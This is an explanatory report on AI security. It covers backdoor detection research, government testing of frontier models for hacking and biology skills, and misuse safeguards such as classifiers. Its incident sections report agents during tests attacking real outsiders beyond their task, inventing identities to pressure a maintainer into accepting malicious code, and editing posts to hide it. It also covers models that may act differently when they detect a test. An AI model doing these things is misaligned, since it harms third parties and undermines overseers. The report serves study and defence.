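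Weight analysis is easier if the defender has the original version of the suspect model, because the defender can search the small difference between the two for anything odd. This helps a company that downloads a modified version of a well-known open-weight model, but it doesn't help anyone check the original.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and can't see the training data. NIST ran the tests with partners. Research teams submitted detectors as software, and NIST ran them on hidden models on machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could inspect the models by hand or adjust a detector during a run. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors.

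The main score was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The table shows the best result for trigger inversion in selected rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Models in the hidden test set | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | 504 | 0.95 |
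| January 2022 | Summarised texts | 420 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Located objects in images | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Recognised malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores measure how well a detector ranks backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones, not the share of backdoors it catches. A detector that scores 0.92 ranks the models well, but the user still has to set a threshold for rejecting a model, and any threshold will miss some backdoors or reject some clean models.

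The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it looks. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, a detector that misses one in three would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. The testers had trained the models so heavily on fixed phrases that a model given only the word "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

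The testers then tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 other language models, whose triggers worked less reliably. Some detectors did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. A less reliable trigger may still be good enough for an attacker if the model has millions of users or the attacker can try repeatedly. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions from a given text, switching to less reliable triggers had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05 points, so results from older language systems can't be relied on for newer ones.

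The general approach carried over from images to text, but teams had to do substantial work on their tools for each new type of model. Detectors often fitted the details of one round too closely, and many were very sensitive to settings such as how long a model had trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gain was less consistent on models held back for a final check.

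False alarms were a problem throughout. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. Such a finding doesn't prove sabotage, but it is still useful to whoever has to fix the model, because an attacker could exploit the shortcut too.

Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The largest models in the TrojAI programme had 9 billion parameters, and the report leaves larger frontier models, reasoning models and agents to future research. Reese and colleagues also write that TrojAI seems to be "ending too soon", though other IARPA and DARPA programmes are expected to continue the work.

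### Attacks on systems in use

DARPA has focused on attacks against AI in military equipment. Its earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked on defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a sticker that makes a camera system misread a sign. These attacks don't require tampering with the model, because they exploit weaknesses it already has.

In March 2025, DARPA invited proposals for its current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which is meant to develop tools and techniques for attacking AI-enabled ground and air systems as an enemy would. The threats include data poisoning, deceptive patches on physical objects and model theft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). Researchers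 have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, and DARPA points out that the results may not show how well they would work in real operations.

DARPA's SABER programme will do little directly for frontier models. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the scenarios to discriminative AI, which sorts or recognises things, and excludes language models.

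Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, with the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal as partners. The government's Integrated Security Fund provided the money, according to LASR (2024). UKAuthority reports that the initial sum was £8.22 million and that the government invited industry to add more. At Oxford, the laboratory supports a first group of ten doctoral students and research on AI supply chains, through which a poisoned dataset or model can reach users. This work can train specialists and produce new methods, but it isn't a testing service for frontier models.

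Backdoor detection has not been an obvious priority for experts either. Gekker and colleagues list data poisoning among the threats, but the ten projects they rank as most important include audits and formal proofs of security properties, not backdoor detection.

### Provenance checks and signed models

Some tampering is easier to prevent than to find afterwards, and developers can help prevent it by signing a finished model. Software reduces the weights file to a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes, and the developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the developer's public key. This stops an attacker who alters the file on a server or uploads an altered copy under a similar name, provided that users check the signature and the secret key stays secret.

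A signature check can detect only changes made after the developer signed the model. If the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, the developer will sign a poisoned model, and it will pass every check.

Provenance records list where the training data came from, which earlier model the developer started with, and who changed what. They can help developers exclude unknown suppliers and help investigators trace a problem, but they can't show that every page in a collection taken from the web is free of tampering. Earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share needed to poison their 13-billion-parameter model.

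### Can anyone certify that a frontier model is clean?

No current method can rule out tampering. A search that finds no trigger doesn't prove that none exists, and for a large language model it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible triggers. A testing body could certify that a model passed certain tests, which would still be useful to a buyer.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, describes backdoors that use digital signatures. The model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce, so finding a trigger by trial would be as hard as forging the signature. Nobody has shown that an attacker has done this to a frontier model, but the result means that testing inputs and outputs, even with better search tools, cannot guarantee in general that a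 model has no backdoor.

A buyer can also skip detection and treat every model as suspect, by retraining it or by filtering and slightly altering its inputs. Reese and colleagues regard this as practical in some cases, but it can leave part of a backdoor in place. It also usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, with no benefit if the model was clean.

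## How do public bodies test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities?

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can be dangerous if it is very good at breaking into computers or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Public testers try to measure these abilities, if possible before release. Britain's AISI, which started in 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. Its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is a useful example because AISI published both the method and the scores.

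### What the developer hands over

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to submit a model, so testing starts with an agreement. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing through a task force that CAISI convenes.

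Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models that customers never see, with reduced safeguards or none, and AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers. If the safeguards stayed on, testers would learn little from a refusal about what the model can do, because a more persistent user might persuade it to comply and a thief could retrain it. Testing without safeguards gives a better idea of the worst case. Separate tests measure whether the safeguards work.

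The result also depends on which checkpoint, or saved state of a model still in development, the testers receive. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which did markedly better. A claim that "the government has tested this model" is therefore incomplete without a date, since the developer may have kept training it after the test.

### Cyber tests with a hidden answer

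AISI's simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI has 95 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. They test skills such as breaking into websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* averages results over five runs of each task. On the harder tasks, a run could use up to 50 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A few weeks later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level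 scores from that test as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score differs by about 4 points between the two AISI reports, while the two models are only about 3 points apart in the second, so these scores don't show which model is better at hacking.

To track progress over time, AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It can then calculate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

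Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend and came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, although AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with older models. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time. A test like this can still show that the newest models are better than older ones, but not by how much, so governments that want to know have to keep paying for harder tests.

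### A 32-step attack on an imitation network

A real intruder has to link many steps across several machines. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI counts the steps it completes.

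| Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps | True success rates that fit this result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The ranges in the last column are wide because ten runs is a small sample. By the usual 95% standard, a true success rate *p* is consistent with 3 successes in 10 runs if it lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10) of 0.3. This margin is 0.19 at *p* = 0.11 and 0.30 at *p* = 0.60, so the true success rate of the first version of Mythos Preview may be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave 2 successes in 10 runs and its later post gives 3 in 10, so a change of one run raised the reported rate by ten percentage points.

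The average number of steps completed is more informative, because it also includes the runs that failed. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Together with the 6 of 10 on The Last Ones, this is fairly good evidence of real improvement.

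The ranges are easier than most real targets because nobody is defending them and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and says it can't tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. It is building ranges with active defences. The tests may also understate what the model can do, because it was still improving when it reached the token limit, and a rich attacker could afford a higher one.

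The table describes the spring of 2026, and the best models of the autumn can probably do more. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its ranges in July, but its summary covers the agents' mistakes and gives no success rates.

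AISI publishes its scores and describes its ranges in outline. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, which turns the findings into advice for businesses. Independent figures were especially useful for Mythos, because sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating. AISI's tests confirmed a real increase in capability, and AISI stated what the tests couldn't show.

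### Biology questions

Biological abilities are harder to test than cyber abilities. A model can safely attack a simulated network, but no responsible tester would ask it to help make a real pathogen. Success in a laboratory also depends on the person doing the experiment. Testers therefore start with written questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts.

In AISI's tests, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in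 their own specialities.

These scores were most useful when they were low, because a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to give a beginner much help that the internet couldn't. Now that models outscore the experts, the tests can no longer rule out the danger. High scores don't prove it either, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

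### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The direct way to measure uplift is to put beginners in a laboratory, give half of them AI models, and compare how far each group gets. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

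The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

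The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and a group of forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result therefore does not prove that AI gave no help.

The researchers therefore made a second estimate that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or helped a good deal, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely for these models and users. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight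 than one planned in advance.

The participants' habits help explain the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice.

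The trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, and two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. No government paid for it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered the main outcome before the work began, which made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

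The trial can't show how much help the models of late 2026 would give. It used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Even for the old models, the result is hard to apply to a real attack, because participants got a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The trial also provides no direct evidence about experts, who can ask better questions and reject bad answers.

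A more up-to-date trial is affordable. This one cost $1.9 million, according to METR, about a fifth of the maximum CAISI could receive for 2026. Time and staff are the bigger obstacles. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks in the laboratory. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In METR's article, one of the trial's researchers proposes running such trials every six months and using them to check whether the quick written tests are still meaningful.

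The proposal assumes that a developer can fix problems after releasing a model. If a trial finds a danger three months after release, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. It can't do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so trials of open-weight models have to take place before release.

It would also help if public bodies decided before a test what result would be alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future repeat of the trial in which AI made success five times as likely. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is only their opinion, but it gives officials a starting point for deciding when to act.

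### The classified US test

On 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told US agencies to create a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for advanced hacking ability (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA consults other officials and uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains how this should work. A developer can ask the government to check a model still in development. If the model is above the threshold, the developer can let federal testers use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, who often test a model shortly before its public launch. The developer doesn't have to wait for the testers to finish, and the government can't use the order to block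 a release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected that such a long review would slow product releases.

Thirty days is enough for ten runs on a cyber range. The novices spent about twice that long in the laboratory, so thirty days would be too short for a similar trial even if the order covered biology.

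But the order is about computer security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. The order came shortly after Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks, which probably explains its focus. The NSA is also well suited to assessing hacking ability and has no obvious expertise in virology.

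A model that could coach someone through dangerous laboratory work but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, since scores in different fields tend to rise together, according to METR's article. It is larger for specialised biology models. Even when a general-purpose model crosses the threshold, the benchmark doesn't test its biological abilities, so that testing is left to CAISI's own agreements.

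The public has learned very little about how the system works. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order may also explain CAISI's silence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order.

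It makes sense to keep the test questions secret because a developer who knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from the answers. Semafor's *View* adds that the real use of the tests may be to give the government early warning of what new models can do, including for its own hacking operations, and that the government would want to keep this private anyway.

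Those reasons don't apply to everything in the framework. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. AISI similarly publishes scores but not the answers. If the US government published its threshold and the list of models it had tested, customers could at least tell which models had been through the process. Publication would also make it easier to check how voluntary the system is. De Mooy notes that while agencies were drafting the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. A company that saw this might not feel free to refuse a request for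 access.

### What the EU has ordered

The European Union contracts out much of this work. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission issued a call for tenders, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, worth about €9 million. One of its six lots covers cyber offence and another chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contractors are to identify how a model could contribute to serious harm and to supply tests for those risks.

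If the Commission divided the money evenly, each lot would get about €1.5 million, roughly the price of one laboratory trial with 153 novices. That can pay for written tests, software and expert workshops, but is unlikely to cover regular laboratory trials as well.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, a legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The tests it is buying could therefore matter more than you would expect from their price, if the office has enough specialists of its own to judge the contractors' work.

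### Tests that reached real people

Testing a capable model without its safeguards is itself risky, as AISI found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had asked for, against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

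In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims at once through software they all use. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

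AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They hadn't broken out to get it, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules, though agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

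The agents' actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run such agents without any network restrictions, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets.

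On 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. But they found out through general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It gives part of the credit to human vigilance and says the margin was narrow in several cases.

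AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to require a reason each time a model is given internet access. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and intends to have METR review the incident independently. These precautions will make testing slower and more expensive, but a public body that asks companies to contain their models has to meet the same standard. AISI's openness about the incident may also help other testers avoid the same mistake.

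### Simulations, and models that recognise them

A safer method is to simulate the outside world too. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, giving it simulated open-source maintainers to deal with. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI reported on 28 September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

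OpenAI's own tests seem to conflict with AISI's result. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Socket counts 34 of the more serious warnings about Astra's behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Both results can be true, because OpenAI simulated its staff's ordinary coding work, while AISI set a hacking challenge with the filters off. A model can behave better at everyday work and still go further when given a hard target to break into. Astra is also more capable, so it may complete attacks that Sol would fail to finish. OpenAI's test is more relevant to whether Astra is safe to use as a coding assistant, and AISI's is more relevant to what could happen if someone got round the filters.

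A model in any simulation may also realise that it is in one, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its own results can show. The model might behave more safely than it would in reality, or it might attack simulated people because it has worked out that they aren't real. Even with the agents' full records from the July incident, AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. More realistic simulations would reduce the problem, but the most realistic test, on the open internet, puts real people at risk.

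## How is misuse of a released model detected and blocked?

Customers normally use a model with its safeguards on, unlike AISI's testers in the Astra experiment. The developer also runs the model on its own servers, so it can block requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Companies built most of these defences themselves, but government specialists have helped design one important filter and have tried to break many others.

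### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Trained refusal, the first layer, sometimes fails because people can phrase a request in endless ways and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls safeguards "modestly effective" for models that run on a company's servers, and doubts that jailbreaking (phrasing or disguising requests to get round the safeguards) will become hard in the near future, if ever. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful questions, so it is much more useful to someone with a long project, such as making a weapon.

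Classifiers form the next layer. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language about what Claude may discuss, generates example conversations from them, and trains classifiers on the examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it also required 23.7% more computing power and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless questions.

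The newer version costs less to run because it uses a small check on every exchange and a larger one only on suspicious exchanges. While Claude writes an answer, a small program called a probe checks the numbers the model is computing for patterns that usually accompany harmful requests. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University. A larger classifier then examines the question and answer together in the flagged exchanges, since an answer can look harmless without the question. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

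Testers made 198,000 attempts to break this version over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it produces answers to all eight test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attacker who got six good answers would not have met this standard but might still have learned a lot. However, some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Anthropic found that such jailbreaks could reduce a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%.

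Filters for hacking cause more trouble for honest users. Security researchers look for flaws in finished programs without the source code, as attackers do, and Anthropic's filters block requests for help with this. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the filters for that model interrupted 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%. Anthropic says false alarms have fallen a lot, but the drop in interruptions alone doesn't prove that, because a filter that missed more attacks would also interrupt less often.

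A developer can verify the identity of a customer, such as a security company or a vaccine laboratory, and then allow it to make requests that the filters block for everyone else. Typing "I am a security researcher" into the chat wouldn't be enough. The developer still has to watch these accounts, since someone could steal one or get a job at an approved company.

### Account patterns and human review

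Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A developer can look for accounts that keep rephrasing a refused request, or for groups of accounts that seem to belong to one person. But repeated rephrasing is weak evidence of bad intent. Models sometimes refuse reasonable requests, and Rescorla points out that this gives ordinary users a reason to try different wording.

Traffic volume isn't a reliable sign of misuse either. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of copying its model through more than 3 million exchanges. Rescorla compares such numbers with the more than 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI reportedly handled in 2025. Three million is 0.15% of one day's queries at that rate, and someone who wants help with a single weapon needs far fewer exchanges.

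Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, and they are the obvious people to decide whether to close an account or call the authorities. But they are slow and expensive, so the automatic layers have to keep the number of cases they receive manageable.

### How nuclear secrets became a filter

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the clearest example of a safeguard that a government helped to build. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. An AI company can't easily judge which nuclear questions are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

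The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). After a year of trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models, NNSA specialists listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

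The two sides then tested the classifier on artificial prompts, because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' chats. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency. NNSA staff checked whether each label was right, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

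Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used artificial prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. With no false alarms, every wrong label was a missed harmful prompt, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless.

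Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 80. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. The test prompts also came from the partnership that designed the classifier, so they probably resembled what it had learned to recognise.

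Anthropic then tried the classifier on some real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but a careful weapons designer would avoid the deliberately alarming prompts that the testers wrote.

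In early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding the company, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic can run the existing classifier without the NNSA, but it would find it much harder to update the list of warning signs alone.

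### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 of 10 million conversations are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will find about 10 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged conversation is really dangerous is

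(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 9,999,990) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the whole set would take about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because catching every real case would add only 0.1 cases on average. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flags to be real. A second check is more practical. If it kept 99% of the real cases and cleared 99% of the false alarms, reviewers would be left with about 100 false alarms and nearly 10 real cases. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so it should use different information, such as the account's other conversations.

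A developer's response to a flag should depend on how reliable the flag is. A refused answer is a small nuisance, so a filter can reasonably block a thousand harmless questions to stop one very dangerous one, but reporting a thousand innocent people to the police to find one criminal would be much harder to defend.

### Would the method work for biology?

The NNSA had an unusual advantage because American law can treat the design of a nuclear weapon as secret even if someone worked it out from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed one on paper from such sources, and the government classified his work and banned its distribution. Few people outside government and its contractors have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with a bomb, so a filter can block such requests with little effect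 on anyone else.

Biology is much more open than the nuclear field. Researchers publish methods for growing, changing and studying viruses because vaccine developers and doctors need them. A student, a vaccine company or a terrorist could ask, in the same words, why a virus grows poorly in a certain type of cell. Even in the nuclear field, it can be hard to tell a researcher from someone trying to build a bomb, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Biology has many more researchers who could be mistaken for the few dangerous users.

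Government biodefence specialists could still use the procedure. They could test a model in a secure setting, list warning signs that they are allowed to share, and check the classifier on artificial conversations. Their list would be most useful for the few topics with little ordinary use, such as making a known pandemic virus more transmissible. For the much larger number of topics with both ordinary and harmful uses, the developer would need identity checks, so that a hospital laboratory could get answers that an anonymous user could not.

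A biology filter may matter more than a nuclear one. Someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Biological materials are easier to get, although checks on DNA orders can stop some buyers.

### What government testers found

AISI and CAISI have tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic by trying to bypass them. For its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, AISI received unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards, models without any safeguards, and internal safety guidance. AISI concentrated on biological misuse.

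Government testing changed what the companies did. Testers found one universal jailbreak at Anthropic so serious that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI's engineers had thought that two flaws in its agent were useless to an attacker, but learned through work with CAISI that an attacker could combine them with a known technique and take over another user's agent about half the time. In this attack the customer is the victim, unlike in cases where a customer asks for help with a weapon.

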